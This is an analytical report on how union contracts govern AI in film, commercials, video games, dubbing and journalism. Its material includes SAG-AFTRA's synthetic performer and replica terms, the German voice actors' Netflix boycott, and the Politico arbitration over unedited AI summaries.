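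The AI-generated man in the crowd meets the definition of a synthetic performer, but the producer may still owe the union nothing for him. SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Theatrical Television MOA* (2023), the memorandum of agreement that followed that year's strike, required notice only when a synthetic performer replaced someone the producer "would have" engaged under the contract. Once the producer has hired the required minimum of background actors, the generated man replaces nobody the contract covers. The 2026 wording is broader because it refers to a role that a human would otherwise perform. But the agents' summary mentions background actors throughout the replica terms and not in the terms on Synthetics, so a producer could argue that the new test protects only principal performers.

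The producer could also create the crowd with conventional visual effects. The 2023 memorandum excludes such effects from its definition of generative AI, even though the result may look the same.

A dragon is an easy case because the 2023 terms expressly leave out non-human characters, which studios have long created digitally. An android that looks exactly like a woman of thirty is harder. The audience would think it was watching an actress, so the android seems to be a Synthetic, but the producer could deny that the part is a "human role". The union could reply that human actors have always played androids.

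Cartoon characters seldom look like human performers, so this definition fits animation poorly. Lang (2026) reports in *SAG-AFTRA TV Animation Deal Boosts Wages, AI Protections* that the union's new animation agreement adopts the AI improvements from the live-action contracts but keeps separate provisions designed for animation.

The detective shows the largest gap in the definition. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Synthetic Performer* (2024), a bulletin for members, confirms that a character with a live performer's voice is not a synthetic performer. A studio could therefore generate the detective's face and body, pay an actor to record the lines, and avoid both the notice and the 2026 test. The actor would be working under a union contract, but for one day in a recording booth instead of two weeks on set. The definition also sets no minimum for how much of the voice a person must supply, so a studio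 might try to rely on a single recorded line.

A separate rule covers faces that AI assembles from real ones. Under the 2023 terms, if a producer puts an actor's name and a facial feature into a prompt and the feature is recognisable in the result, the producer must get that actor's consent and bargain over the use. A character with one actor's eyes and another's mouth requires consent from both. Once the actors have agreed, the producer does not have to discuss the character with the union.

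### From a duty to bargain to a test of value

In 2023 the companies promised to notify the union and bargain in good faith over "appropriate consideration, if any". Good-faith bargaining does not oblige either side to agree, so a studio could have listened to the union, offered nothing and used a synthetic performer anyway. If a studio broke the rule, the union could go to arbitration, but only to recover money.

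DLA Piper (2023) noted that some members voted against the 2023 contract because it allowed synthetic performers at all. Justine Bateman, a former member of the union's national board, objected in KCRW's *Inside the SAG-AFTRA’s contract’s AI language* that the writers and directors had won definitions of their jobs as human and the actors had not. Such a definition would probably have done less than Bateman hoped, since the WGA's definition of a writer doesn't stop a studio from generating a script. SAG-AFTRA (2025) and the advertisers agreed in their commercials contract that only humans are "performers", but it still lets advertisers use synthetic performers.

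In the 2026 film and television contract, producers also accept a principle "strongly favoring human performances" and agree that people will continue to do the work the contract covers. Neither promise sets a number, so a studio could give a few small parts to AI performers and plausibly claim to have kept both.

A more specific term covers human parts that an actor would otherwise play. Producers state that they "do not intend" to give such a part to a Synthetic unless doing so brings "significant additional value" to the film. The union has a good argument that the parties meant this as a binding promise, because it can arbitrate a violation of any of these terms. A studio might still argue that the clause describes only its present plans, which it is free to change.

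The contract does not define "significant additional value", as insiders told TheWrap. It does require the producer to show that the Synthetic adds value compared with both an actor in person and a digital replica, which rules out many of the obvious justifications. For example, the union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, says producers have told the union that they want synthetic performers for things no human could safely or physically do. A digital replica can usually do those things too, and a real actor is paid for its use.

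It is less clear whether saving money counts as value. The value must be to "the motion picture", which suggests a benefit the audience would notice. A producer could argue that the savings on ten small parts paid for a better battle scene. An arbitrator would have good reason to reject this, because the same argument would justify replacing almost any performer.

The last change in the 2026 terms is that damages "will not necessarily be limited" to the pay a human actor would have earned. An arbitrator may therefore award more, but doesn't have to. If damages were limited to that pay, a producer who broke the rule would lose little more than the cost of obeying it.

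### A generated mountain guide

Suppose a studio that has signed the contract will start filming a thriller on 1 March 2027. A mountain guide appears in two scenes, a conversation in a hut and a fatal fall. The producer wants to generate the guide's face and voice with AI. An actor paid the minimum rate would need four days to play the part and would earn $5,132.

1. **Definition.** The guide looks human, resembles no real performer and has a generated voice, and no actor has the part. He is a Synthetic in a human role.
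2. **Notice.** The producer must notify SAG-AFTRA and follow what the agents' summary calls a "strict notice and bargaining schedule". The summary gives no number of days, but Crabtree-Ireland expects the whole process, including any arbitration, to take about a month. To be safe, the producer should give notice by the end of January.
3. **Bargaining.** The producer says that the fall is too dangerous for an actor. The union answers that the studio could film an actor in the hut and use the actor's replica for the fall. The producer now has to explain what a generated guide would add.
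4. **Settlement.** The producer may decide to cast an actor after all. Or the union may accept the generated guide in return for a payment, which the two sides would have to negotiate because the summary mentions no set price.
5. **Arbitration.** If they cannot agree and the producer goes ahead, the union can claim damages. An arbitrator who found no significant additional value might award $5,132, or several times as much.

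The producer would have a better case if the guide were a ghost with a different stranger's face in every shot, since a replica reproduces only one actor. Crabtree-Ireland gave another example that might pass the test, a character who is synthetic in the story, such as a computer-generated assistant.

### The "Tilly tax"

Before the 2026 talks, many people expected SAG-AFTRA to ask for a fixed payment instead. A producer who used a synthetic performer would have paid a compensation fund what a union member would have earned for the role. The proposal became known as the "Tilly tax", after Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated character presented as an actress. The British studio Particle6 unveiled Norwood in 2025 after producing some 2,000 versions, according to CBS News' *AI actor Tilly Norwood set to star in first feature film*.

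The tax would have made studios pay for replacing an actor. If generating the mountain guide cost $1,000, the studio would save $4,132 without the tax by not hiring an actor. With the tax, it would pay $6,132, so it would choose the generated guide only if he were worth at least $1,000 more to the film than an actor.

The payment would also have addressed Bateman's 2023 complaint, in Backstage's *Unpacking SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Regulations*, that synthetic performers "aren't going to pay dues" or contribute to pension and health plans. Those plans depend on contributions that employers make when they hire actors, so each replaced role leaves less money for the other members' benefits.

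Bateman also predicted fewer sets, crew members and drivers, and those savings point to a weakness in the tax. If generating the fall saved the studio $50,000 on a mountain location, an extra $5,132 would hardly affect its decision. A fixed price would also have let studios replace as many actors as they could pay for. Under the value test, the union can object no matter how much a studio offers.

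Two studio sources told TheWrap that the AMPTP would not consider the tax because the studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical. The studios had given much the same reason for refusing to set a price on AI training. They accepted the negotiation and arbitration process instead, which lets them argue for each use when it arises.

### What advertisers pay

Advertisers had already agreed to a payment in 2025, and TheWrap gives it the same nickname. Their contract, which runs until March 2028, forbids them to use a synthetic performer "primarily or materially" to save money on performers. GALA's *New SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contract Is Now in Effect*, an article from a network of advertising lawyers, describes the rule as a ban on making cost the primary motive. The contract is stricter, because an advertiser also breaks it if cost was an important secondary reason.

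If a commercial has a synthetic performer and at least one human principal performer on camera, the advertiser must pay 1.5 session fees for the synthetic performer, plus benefit contributions. This money goes to the union's benefit plans rather than to an actor. The wording is ambiguous about use and holding fees, which an actor receives while an advertiser runs a commercial or keeps the right to run it. The advertiser may owe those fees in full, or may only have to include them when calculating its contributions.

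The difference is large. The table assumes a session fee of $1,000, use and holding fees of $10,000, and the contract's standard contribution rate of 23.5%.

| Performer | Calculation | Cost to the advertiser |
|---|---|---|
| Human | $11,000 in fees, plus contributions on them | $13,585 |
| Synthetic, with use and holding fees owed in full | $1,500 + $10,000, plus contributions on the $1,500 | $11,852.50 |
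| Synthetic, with those fees counted only for contributions | $1,500, plus contributions on $11,500 | $4,202.50 |

The cheaper reading is more plausible because an advertiser who uses a synthetic performer to save money must, as a penalty, pay the plans what a human would have earned, which is $11,000 in this example. If the ordinary payment were already $11,852.50, that penalty would make little sense unless it came on top. But under the cheaper reading, an advertiser still keeps most of the saving after making the ordinary payment, so actors have to rely on the rule against using synthetic performers to save money. To enforce it, the union would have to prove an advertiser's motive, and few advertisers will record that they wanted to save money.

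The contract sets no amount for commercials that have only synthetic performers. The advertiser and the union must negotiate a contribution, "if any". An advertiser who uses no human performers in a commercial therefore avoids the fixed charge and might negotiate a lower one.

Actors have more control over prompts in commercials than in films. An advertiser needs a performer's consent to put their name, photograph or recording into a prompt to create a synthetic performer, even if nobody would recognise the performer in the result. The advertiser must pay the performer at least one session fee, but then owes nothing more under the synthetic performer rules. In the example, this could reduce the cost from $4,202.50 to little more than $1,000, unless the performer asks for more.

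Advertisers also need SAG-AFTRA's consent to train generative AI on performances made under the contract, a veto the union did not get from the film studios.

### Whether uncertainty is enough to deter studios

Crabtree-Ireland defends the 2026 film terms by arguing that studios don't know what an arbitrator will decide, and "that uncertainty is itself a deterrent". This is persuasive for a part like the mountain guide, because few producers would risk a month's delay and an unknown award to save $5,132.

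It is less persuasive for a leading role. If a star would cost $2 million and the studio is planning the film two years ahead, a month of bargaining is a minor inconvenience. The studio could also design the character to pass the test, for example by writing a story about an artificial person. The possible damages would be higher too, but a large studio could afford them more easily than a small producer could.

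RedShark News' *No more strikes?* reports that critics within the union argue the test is too vague to hold up and that studios will push its limits. It adds that the union cannot call a strike over AI until 2030. If the first arbitrator accepts a weak justification, SAG-AFTRA will be bound by the wording for the rest of the contract. A large award in that first case would probably deter studios more than the wording does now.

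The critics are right that the terms fall well short of a ban. TheWrap thought no union could negotiate a ban because studios were already experimenting with AI so much. Ivy Kagen Bierman, a lawyer at Loeb & Loeb, saw an advantage in the open wording, because the two sides can discuss real projects and use what they learn to write more concrete terms next time. Those later terms would help future actors more than anyone who loses a part before 2030.

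No notice, negotiation or arbitration under the 2026 terms appears to have become public by early December 2026. This is only weak evidence that the terms are working, because producers notify the union privately, arbitration hearings are private, and many of the films that started shooting after July are unfinished.

Tilly Norwood, the best-known synthetic performer, may never come under the contract. On 6 July 2026 Particle6 announced that it was developing *Misaligned*, a feature film with Norwood in the lead. The New York Sun's *AI ‘Actor’ Tilly Norwood to Lead First Feature Film* quotes the actors' union's response that the character has "no life experience to draw from, no emotion". Norwood's creator, Eline van der Velden, a former actor, says the character creates work for Hollywood creatives and does not take jobs from actors, according to CBS News' *Tilly Norwood's creator insists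 the AI actor is creating Hollywood jobs*.

Unless Particle6 signs the SAG-AFTRA contract, it does not have to notify the union or show that Norwood adds any value. It would need to sign a union contract to cast SAG-AFTRA members in the other roles, but it would not have that reason to sign if the entire cast were synthetic.

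## Voice acting in games, dubbing and voice licensing

A film actor can usually prove that a digital replica copies them, because the audience sees their face. A voice actor who plays an orc, a robot and several villagers may struggle to do so, since few players could name the actor behind any of them. The contract that ended the video game strike in 2025 requires performers' consent and payment for a replica, but only if it is "objectively identifiable" as a particular performer.

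### Easy to copy, hard to trace

A developer can build a usable voice model from a few minutes of clean speech, and a working voice actor may have hours of it online in games, adverts and demo reels. The actor doesn't have to attend a scan and may never learn that their voice was copied. *Hollywood's video game actors want to avoid a strike*, a 2024 ABC News report, described performers' fear that game makers would train AI on their voices and then stop hiring them.

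A game may also hide the source of a performance. A sound designer can mix two actors' voices to make one alien's voice. In performance capture, sensors record an actor's movements and a computer applies them to a character. The result nearly always blends several people's work, according to a chart of both sides' proposals that SAG-AFTRA published in March 2025.

Much voice work is non-union. An actor who records a corporate video or a small studio's game often works under only the client's contract, which may allow any use of the recording.

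### When a game character counts as a replica

The Interactive Media Agreement is SAG-AFTRA's contract with the large game companies. *Voice Actors to Vote on New Video Game Agreement Regarding AI* (Slator, 2025) lists Activision, Electronic Arts, Take-Two and Disney among the companies that negotiated it. The previous agreement was due to expire in November 2022, and the two sides extended it month by month until the union called a strike in July 2024. *Video game performers approve contract to officially end nearly yearlong strike* (The Star, 2025) reports that 95% of those voting approved the new contract in July 2025. It runs until 31 October 2028.

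Under SAG-AFTRA's Interactive Media Agreement, a vocal replica is a model made primarily from an actor's recordings for union games. It must generate speech the actor never recorded, in place of the actor, and the speech must be objectively identifiable as that actor, "including in the role of a character". A visual replica counts only if the company uses it for scripted cinematic scenes, according to *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*, a summary by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz.

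In March 2025, SAG-AFTRA had instead proposed testing whether a company could identify the performer from contracts or other business records because, it explained, "We mostly perform characters that are not identifiable as us."

Suppose an actor records the growls of a swamp monster, and the studio uses them to generate 600 more. Under the union's test, the actor's contract would have settled whose voice it was. Under the agreed test, the actor has to argue that players recognise the monster and that nobody else has voiced it. The union agreement's pay rules give that argument some support, because they count a single "monster" sound as a line, so the parties evidently expected some monsters to qualify. The argument would be much weaker for an actor who voices a guard shouting two words. Davis+Gilbert's *SAG-AFTRA's New Video Game Agreement* (2025), a briefing for producers, notes that the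 agreement doesn't clearly define "objectively identifiable", so companies and the union may disagree over individual cases.

A model that blends two actors might count as a replica of neither, because the companies told the union that a replica meant one performer matched to one character. The union asked in March that companies at least tell actors about any blending, but its 2 May proposal no longer included this request.

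Independently created replicas are a separate category. They are made by using other recordings, such as a podcast interview, or by typing the performer's name into a generative AI system. The performer must have worked under a SAG-AFTRA contract in the previous three years and must not be employed on the game in question. The company needs the performer's consent, but the performer has to negotiate the pay, with no union minimum except for speech generated during play. Film actors also had no minimum for these replicas until their 2026 contract set one.

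A character's name may not count as a performer's name. A studio could ask a general-purpose voice generator for "Captain Vane" and get a voice very like that of the actor who plays the captain, without typing the actor's name. SAG-AFTRA complained in its *Comparison of Union and Employer Proposals as of May 2, 2025* (2025) that companies could use prompts based on their own characters to avoid the contract entirely.

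### What each side gave up

The table compares the two sides' positions in March 2025 with the outcome. Where accounts of the final agreement leave a point unclear, the table gives the position in May.

| Issue | Union in March | Companies in March | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the performer | Business records are enough | The result must be objectively identifiable | The companies' test |
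| Recordings made before the contract | Covered, whatever their source | Not covered | By May, companies accepted full terms for recordings from union games and weaker terms for others |
| Blended voices | Company tells the actor | No duty to tell | No duty in either side's May proposals |
| Unlimited generated dialogue for one fee | Refused | Five times scale | No such buyout |
| Speech generated during play | Five times scale every year | Five times scale, once | 7.5 times scale, once |
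| Report on use of a replica | Lines or shots, sent to actor and union | No firm commitment | Report within 90 days of release |
| AI characters that copy nobody | Company gives the union a list | No list | No list in either side's May proposals |

SAG-AFTRA made its largest concession on which performances the contract covers, while the companies made theirs on older recordings, which they had wanted to exclude. The union had said that excluding them would make the AI protections "useless", since a company could build its models from work it already held.

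The companies also abandoned a proposal called "Negotiated Use Rights". Under it, a performer could have agreed to let a company use a replica for any purpose in return for at least ten times scale. The union objected that this would let companies avoid its basic protections, and the proposal does not appear in either side's May documents.

Game performers have less protection than film actors against characters generated entirely by AI. The union called its decision not to restrict such characters in games "a very large accommodation". It asked only for the list, then dropped that request. A game company can probably generate a shopkeeper who resembles no real performer without telling anyone.

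The same is probably true if the company trained the shopkeeper's voice on union recordings. In May, SAG-AFTRA wrote that it did not want to police what companies put into their systems, only to protect performers affected by what those systems produced. An actor whose recordings helped train a general speech model could therefore claim replica pay only if the model produced a voice identifiable as the actor's.

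### One game, a series and a placeholder

As in film, an actor must give separate signed consent based on a reasonably specific description of the use. In games, that description includes whether the role involves profanity or racial slurs and whether the replica will generate speech during play. The last detail matters because nobody can know in advance what such a character will say.

The company needs new consent to use the replica in another game, just as it would for another film, unless the actor agreed at the start to its use across a franchise. SAG-AFTRA noted in May that the parties had not agreed on a definition of a franchise. A fantasy game and its sequel would surely qualify, but a racing game with the same characters might not. An actor could avoid the dispute by asking the company to list the games.

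A company also needs no consent to use a replica for pre-production material in a franchise the actor has already worked on. Writers often test a scene with a temporary voice, known as a scratch track, before they record the final one. The companies' last published offer, which SAG-AFTRA released as *Last, Best, and Final A.I. Proposal* (2025), set the price for this use at one scale payment. Davis+Gilbert stress that the exception does not cover anything the company releases to the public. The exception still lets a studio rewrite and test an actor's part for months without telling the actor.

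### The price of generated speech

A company pays one session fee for every 300 lines of dialogue, or part of 300, that it generates while making a game. A line averages ten words or is a single sound. The union's examples use a session fee of about $1,000, and the table does the same for simplicity.

| Use of the vocal replica | Session fees | Minimum pay |
|---|---|---|
| 250 lines | 1 | $1,000 |
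| 900 lines | 3 | $3,000 |
| 4,500 lines | 15 | $15,000 |
| 4,500 lines under the buyout the companies wanted in April | 6 | $6,000 for three years' use |
| Any amount of speech generated during play | 7.5 | $7,500 |

The buyout would have allowed unlimited dialogue for one payment. SAG-AFTRA argued that a company would offer it only when it expected to need more than six sessions' worth of material, so the buyout would never raise a minor actor's pay and would cut a lead actor's. Most performers worked fewer than about seven sessions on a game, but some worked 40 or 70. The companies said that some uses were hard to track. This was a reasonable point about speech generated during play, but not about recorded dialogue, because they already counted that. Kim (2025), in *SAG-AFTRA Scores Big Win Against AI in Gaming Industry Battle*, reports that the final agreement did not include the buyout.

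SAG-AFTRA accepted a single payment for speech that AI generates during play, such as the lines of the AI-voiced Darth Vader that *Fortnite* players could talk to in 2025. GamesBeat's *SAG-AFTRA board approves agreement with game companies on AI and new contract* gives the minimum as 7.5 times scale. That is about $7,500, which would pay for 2,250 lines at the ordinary rate. A popular character could exceed that on its first morning, since 1,000 players hearing three lines each would bring the total to 3,000.

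The union's March proposal of five times scale a year would have paid an actor $50,000 over ten years, compared with $7,500 under the final terms. The union gave up annual payments because it accepted that switching the function off in an old game might be too difficult and costly for companies. The concession was large because the games most likely to use this technology are the ones companies keep running for years.

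Performance capture actors did even worse. In March, the union asked for 500% of scale for each session if a company didn't track how it reused an actor's movements. The companies' last published offer was 125% to 135% for reuse in another game. For ten sessions at $1,000 each, the union's proposal would pay $50,000 and the companies' offer at most $13,500. Under their offer, the companies would also pay only once, however long they kept using the movements.

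To check any of these sums, actors need to know how the company used the replica. They can't learn this by playing, because nobody can play a 100-hour game often enough to hear every line. In March, the companies said they could not yet provide all the information the union wanted. Under the final agreement, within 90 days of the game's release, they must send the actor a report that identifies the characters and explains how they calculated the pay.

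The report may still omit the most useful number, which is how many lines the character spoke. The companies' last offer let them state either the calculation or the negotiated payment, so an actor paid $7,500 for speech generated during play might learn only the fee, which they already know.

### When the actor strikes and the replica does not

Kim quotes Sarah Elmaleh, who chaired the union's negotiating committee, as saying that a replica could turn actors into "an unprecedented type of scab—a simulation of themselves". The companies first offered to suspend consent only for games the union was striking against. Actors could decide whether to work on games exempt from the 2024 strike, but under that offer a company with an actor's replica could have made that decision for them.

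Their April offer let actors suspend consent to replicas during a strike for exempt games too, but actors who did so would have had to repay part of their fee. An actor who had received $6,000, with half the work still to generate, might have owed $3,000 while strike pay was their only income. The last published offer appears to replace repayment with a right for the company to finish generating material it had already paid for. This right would still have helped a company that paid for large amounts of dialogue shortly before a strike.

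The final contract lets performers suspend consent during a strike. But Slator reports that they cannot do so once a company has built their replica into a game to generate speech during play, so the game could keep producing new lines in a striking actor's voice. SAG-AFTRA's *Interim Interactive Media Agreement*, which smaller companies could sign during the 2024–25 strike, suspended consent in any strike.

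The exception gives companies a reason to use live generation in games that earn money continuously, because a strike would then interrupt those games less. A union that wanted to stop those games in 2028 would have to rely on its members refusing to record anything new.

### Licensing a voice to an AI company

An actor can also license their voice to a company that supplies it to game developers. In January 2024 SAG-AFTRA announced an agreement with Replica Studios, a voice-AI company, that let members license replicas of their voices for games and other interactive media. The union said affected members of its voiceover community had approved it. PC Gamer's *Actors union SAG-AFTRA announces ethical AI agreement with Replica* reported that many established voice actors disagreed, and noted that the announcement gave few specifics.

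The objections were understandable, because a licensed voice competes with its owner and with every other actor who might have got the part. The argument for the agreement is that some actors will license their voices anyway, and a union contract can at least set minimum terms. The National Association of Voice Actors (NAVA) took questions on the deal. Its *Replica Studios AMA* (2024) lists the deal and the film and television agreement as SAG-AFTRA contracts that already had replica terms, while the games contract was still in negotiation.

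The 2025 games contract, the Interactive Media Agreement (IMA), made the terms of such licences more important. A company can use an independently created replica without seeking consent or bargaining under the contract if it gets the replica from a third party the performer has authorised. SAG-AFTRA warned members that any outside replica they licensed "could be used on an IMA videogame without being subject to this contract".

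Suppose a game needs 3,000 generated lines from one actor. If the studio builds the replica from the actor's recordings for its own games, it must get the actor's consent and pay ten session fees ($10,000). If it gets the voice from a licensing company that built the model from separate recordings, the actor receives whatever the licence provides, which might be a share of a $500 subscription.

The licence therefore has to contain the protections that the games contract leaves out:

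- **Pay:** a fee for the recording session covers the actor's time, but the actor also needs a payment for each game or each batch of lines. Otherwise the voice company earns more as the voice becomes popular and the actor doesn't.
- **Term:** an end date lets the actor ask for more money or withdraw. The licence should specify whether the company must delete the model then or only stop generating new speech.
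- **Renewed consent:** approval for each game lets the actor turn down a racist character or a competitor of a regular employer. Consent given once for "interactive media" does not.
- **Strikes:** the actor needs a right to suspend the licence, because a studio might otherwise order the voice from a supplier while the actor is on strike.

Such licences also need a term covering what happens if the company fails, since its collection of voices may be what a buyer most wants. SAG-AFTRA's *Contract Bulletin A.I. for Interactive* tells performers that, under the union's contract for independent games, a buyer of a bankrupt company's assets would need fresh consent because actors consent to one project at a time. An actor who gave a voice company a general ten-year licence could not make that argument.

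### Television animation

The test of whether a replica is recognisable as a performer's is easier to meet in animation than in games. SAG-AFTRA said in 2025 that its animation agreement already let performers use business records to show that a replica was theirs, and it proposed the same rule for games. An actor who voices a swamp monster could therefore have a clear claim if a studio generated new growls for an animated television series, but only a disputable one if it generated them for a game.

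The union's 2024 television animation contract was its first with AI protections specifically for voice actors, according to Lang. The two 2026 agreements, one for television and one for basic cable, keep animation terms that presumably include the business-records test. Ray reports that about 95% of those voting approved the agreements, which apply retroactively from 1 July 2026 until 30 June 2030. Wages rise by 12.6% over that period.

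Some of the live-action gains are more useful in animation than others. The rule that "scripted" means a script the performer actually received suits voice work, because a studio can replace a line of animated dialogue without refilming. The protection for replicas made without a scan also matters, because a studio can copy a voice from an episode's recordings alone. Restrictions on palm prints and iris scans will seldom matter to voice actors.

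### Dubbing with the original actor's voice

According to the Association of Talent Agents, the 2026 film and television contract requires a studio to get an actor's consent before dubbing their performance with a replica, but only for films whose main shooting begins on or after 1 July 2027.

Whether a studio needs consent under this contract depends on when shooting starts, not when the film is dubbed. If a thriller starts shooting on 15 June 2027, the studio can use a clone of its American star's voice for the German version without the star's consent, even if it makes that version in 2035. If shooting starts three weeks later, the studio needs the star's consent. The contract will therefore not prevent studios from dubbing a large catalogue of older films this way without consent.

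The agents' summary does not specify what the star earns for agreeing. The usual formula pays for the days an actor would have worked in person, but an American who speaks no German would never have recorded the German version, so a studio could argue that it owes nothing under the formula. An actor should settle the fee before consenting.

The rule also does not protect the German actor who would otherwise have dubbed the role. That actor is not a party to the American contract and loses the job if the star consents. The star might have good artistic reasons to consent, because audiences abroad would hear a version of the star's own voice for the first time.

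SAG-AFTRA has a separate localisation contract for the English versions of games brought to the United States from abroad. Under its terms (SAG-AFTRA, 2024), a company pays an extra half session fee, or $500 at $1,000 a session, for unlimited reuse of an actor's recordings in later games and add-ons. The fee covers only what a person recorded, so the company must pay separately for any new lines from a replica.

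### The German boycott of Netflix

German voice actors began refusing work for Netflix in early January 2026, according to the actor Vivien Faber, cited in heise online's *Dispute over AI clause*. They objected to a new contract clause that lets Netflix use their recordings for AI training. The refusal affected Netflix's own productions and exclusive titles, for which the company arranges the dubbing. Other films often come to Netflix already dubbed into German.

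The association of German voice actors, VDS, supported a boycott of Netflix that Reuters' *German voice actors boycott Netflix over AI training concerns* (2026) called grassroots. Slator's *German Voice Actors Challenge Netflix Over AI Dubbing* reports that VDS represents about 600 performers, who fear that their recordings will help train AI to replace them. VDS gave Netflix some credit for being the first streaming service to address AI in its contracts "rather than sweeping it under the rug".

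A clause on digital replicas would not resolve the German objection. A speech model trained on recordings of hundreds of dubbing actors could learn how German dialogue should sound and then speak in a voice that belongs to none of them, or help an American star's replica speak convincing German. In either case, no single dubbing actor could show that the result copied their voice.

American film actors have not won the veto over training that the Germans want, although SAG-AFTRA has one in its contract for commercials.

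VDS also demanded that actors who refuse to let their voices be used for AI training face no professional disadvantage. That would be as hard to enforce as a similar promise to actors who refuse a scan. *Netflix, AI and dubbing artists*, an article in the online retailer Galaxus' magazine, reports that Peter Flechtner no longer voices the character Hopper in the animated series *Stranger Things: Tales from '85* and presents this as a case of Netflix replacing a well-known voice. German viewers often know a foreign star by one dubbing actor's voice, which gives established actors some leverage, but viewers of a new series with unfamiliar characters have no familiar voice to miss.

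### Voice actors without a union contract

A freelance voice actor can ask for AI terms in a rider. NAVA and United Voice Artists, an international coalition of voice actors' groups, offer such riders.

The disputes over games and dubbing suggest that the rider needs to prohibit both cloning the actor's voice and training a general model on the recording, because a ban on cloning alone would not stop the training. The rider should cover the recordings themselves and not only "identifiable" results, because a freelancer has even less chance than a union of proving whose voice a model imitates. If the actor agrees to a replica, the rider should name the project and the fee.

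The rider should also require the client to get the same promise it makes to the actor from anyone else who receives the recording. A company that commissions a training video may hire a production studio, which hires the actor and later sends the files to an editor and a hosting platform. If only the studio signs the rider, the actor has no contract with the other three. Audiobook narrators need this clause just as much, because an author's right to insist on a human narrator doesn't limit how the recording is used afterwards.

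The best evidence that clients will accept such terms comes from union work. Michigan Public reported that during the games strike, 49 companies signed interim agreements for more than 120 games, promising performers extra pay and the ability to consent to AI use. Elmaleh said that many employers were "more than willing" to agree to this. Consent terms are therefore workable for many studios. But those companies signed to get access to union performers during a strike, while a client who dislikes a freelancer's rider can hire someone else.

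## How AI clauses are enforced and where enforcement fails

To enforce an AI clause, someone has to discover that a company used AI, prove it, show that the clause covers that use, bring the claim to someone with the power to decide it, and obtain a remedy. Journalists at Politico did all of this and got two AI tools withdrawn 21 months after the first one appeared. Politico had published the tools' output and a union ran the case, two advantages that many writers and performers lack.

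### The union's route and the author's

Under a collective agreement, a claim usually starts with a grievance, a written complaint that the employer has broken the contract. The union and the employer try to settle it, and if they fail, the union can take it to arbitration. The member does not have to hire a lawyer, but the union normally decides whether to pursue the claim and may accept a settlement the member dislikes.

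When a publisher breaches a contract, the author has to bring the claim alone. Suppose a publisher trains an in-house tool on a novel although the contract clearly forbids it. If a training licence would have sold for $2,500 and the author was due 85%, the author has lost $2,125. A lawyer who charges $400 an hour would use that up in less than six hours. In the United States each side normally pays its own lawyer, even after winning, so most authors would probably send a letter of complaint and stop there. A clause that makes the loser pay both sides' costs would help an author with a strong case, but it could ruin one who loses.

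| Step | Union member | Author acting alone |
|---|---|---|
| Discover the use | Colleagues tell the union, which can question the employer | The publisher discloses it, or the author finds out by chance |
| Prove it | The union can request relevant records before a hearing | A court can order the publisher to hand over records, but only once the author has sued |
| Show that the wording covers it | One ruling can guide later disputes under the same agreement | The ruling interprets one author's contract |
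| Reach a decision | Arbitration, which the union pays for | Usually a court, at the author's expense |
| Obtain a remedy | Pay, an order to follow the contract, or a negotiated change | Usually money for a loss the author can prove |

An author who has reserved the training rights may also have a copyright claim. US law lets a court award $750 or more per infringed work without proof of loss, if the author registered the copyright in time. The publisher could still argue that training is fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission.

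### The Politico case

The PEN Guild, which belongs to the NewsGuild, the main US union for journalists, represents more than 225 journalists at Politico and its sister publication E&E News. The PEN Guild's first contract, ratified in 2024, has two relevant terms on AI. Politico must give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before it introduces AI tools that would materially affect journalists' duties or could lead to layoffs. If it uses AI to help with newsgathering, it must follow its own ethical standards and "involve human oversight". MediaPost's *AI Fail* quotes the wording, which gives "collection, organization, recording or maintenance of information" as examples of newsgathering.

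The dispute concerned two tools:

- **Live Summaries** turned live coverage of the 2024 Democratic National Convention and the vice-presidential debate into short items near the top of Politico's home page. The arbitrator found that nobody had edited them, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025). MediaPost's account is a little kinder to Politico: editors had some control but could barely keep up.
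- **Report Builder**, made with a company called CapitolAI, wrote 500-word policy reports for paying subscribers from Politico's archive. No editor checked them.

Both tools made mistakes. A live summary used the phrase "criminal migrants", which Politico's style guide bars, and the union alleged that Politico removed errors quietly without following its correction procedure (Roush, 2025, *Politico/E&E News reporters go to arbitration over AI*). Report Builder described *Roe v. Wade*, the abortion ruling that the Supreme Court overturned in 2022, as still law. It also invented lobbying causes for groups that do not exist.

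The table counts from the convention's opening day.

| Date | Event | Time since first use |
|---|---|---|
| 19 August 2024 | The convention opens | – |
| August 2024 | The union files its first grievance | Less than two weeks |
| 1 October 2024 | Politico uses Live Summaries again, for the debate | 43 days |
| March 2025 | Politico launches Report Builder | About 7 months |
| 11 July 2025 | Arbitration hearing | 326 days |
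| 26 November 2025 | The arbitrator rules for the union | 464 days |
| 22 May 2026 | The union announces that Politico will withdraw both tools | 641 days |

The union's announcement dates the grievances over both tools to August 2024, but Report Builder did not exist then, so the first grievance can only have concerned the summaries. Politico launched Report Builder without notice while the union was already challenging the summaries.

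### Why the union won

Politico mainly argued that the AI terms did not apply. Workers told Reiber (2025), in *AI in Court*, that the company had at first said the summaries were "just transcripts" and could not affect reporters' jobs, because reporters do not transcribe. It also denied that the summaries were newsgathering. Politico's deputy editor-in-chief, Joe Schatz, testified that Report Builder was "outside the newsroom" because product and engineering staff had built it and editors did not review its reports. When asked whether he would publish some of the tool's error-filled output as articles, Schatz said no, because the information "does not reflect reality", according to Roush (2025), in *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn’t be held to editorial standards*.

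Politico's argument about Report Builder had some basis, because the oversight term covers newsgathering and the tool rearranged news that reporters had already gathered. But if the arbitrator had accepted it, Politico could have avoided the contract by giving every AI project to its engineers. Politico could also have used the lack of human review, which was the union's complaint, as a defence.

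The arbitrator rejected Politico's narrow definition of newsgathering. He wrote that it was difficult to "imagine a more literal example of newsgathering" than capturing a live feed to summarise and publish it, as quoted in *Landmark AI Arbitration Victory* (2025), an article by the technology company TokenRing. The contract's examples support his reading, because a tool that captures a live feed is collecting and recording information. The published extracts include less of his reasoning on why Report Builder broke the oversight term, but he considered some of its material "erroneous and even absurd", as quoted in Techdirt's *Politico’s Union Journalists Win Key Ruling In Battle Against Lazy, Undercooked AI*.

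He also wrote that if accuracy and accountability were the standard, AI "as used in these instances" could not yet rival human work. Those words limit the finding to two tools whose output was unedited. Politico could still argue that a better system, with an editor checking its output, complies.

The meaning of the contract decided the case, since the union could establish the facts with little trouble. Its members could read the summaries on their own home page, and it was simple to check whether Politico had given 60 days' notice. The failure to give notice would have broken the contract even if every summary had been perfect. The mistakes in the summaries mattered to the claim about oversight and probably made the tools harder for Politico to defend afterwards.

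### A slow remedy

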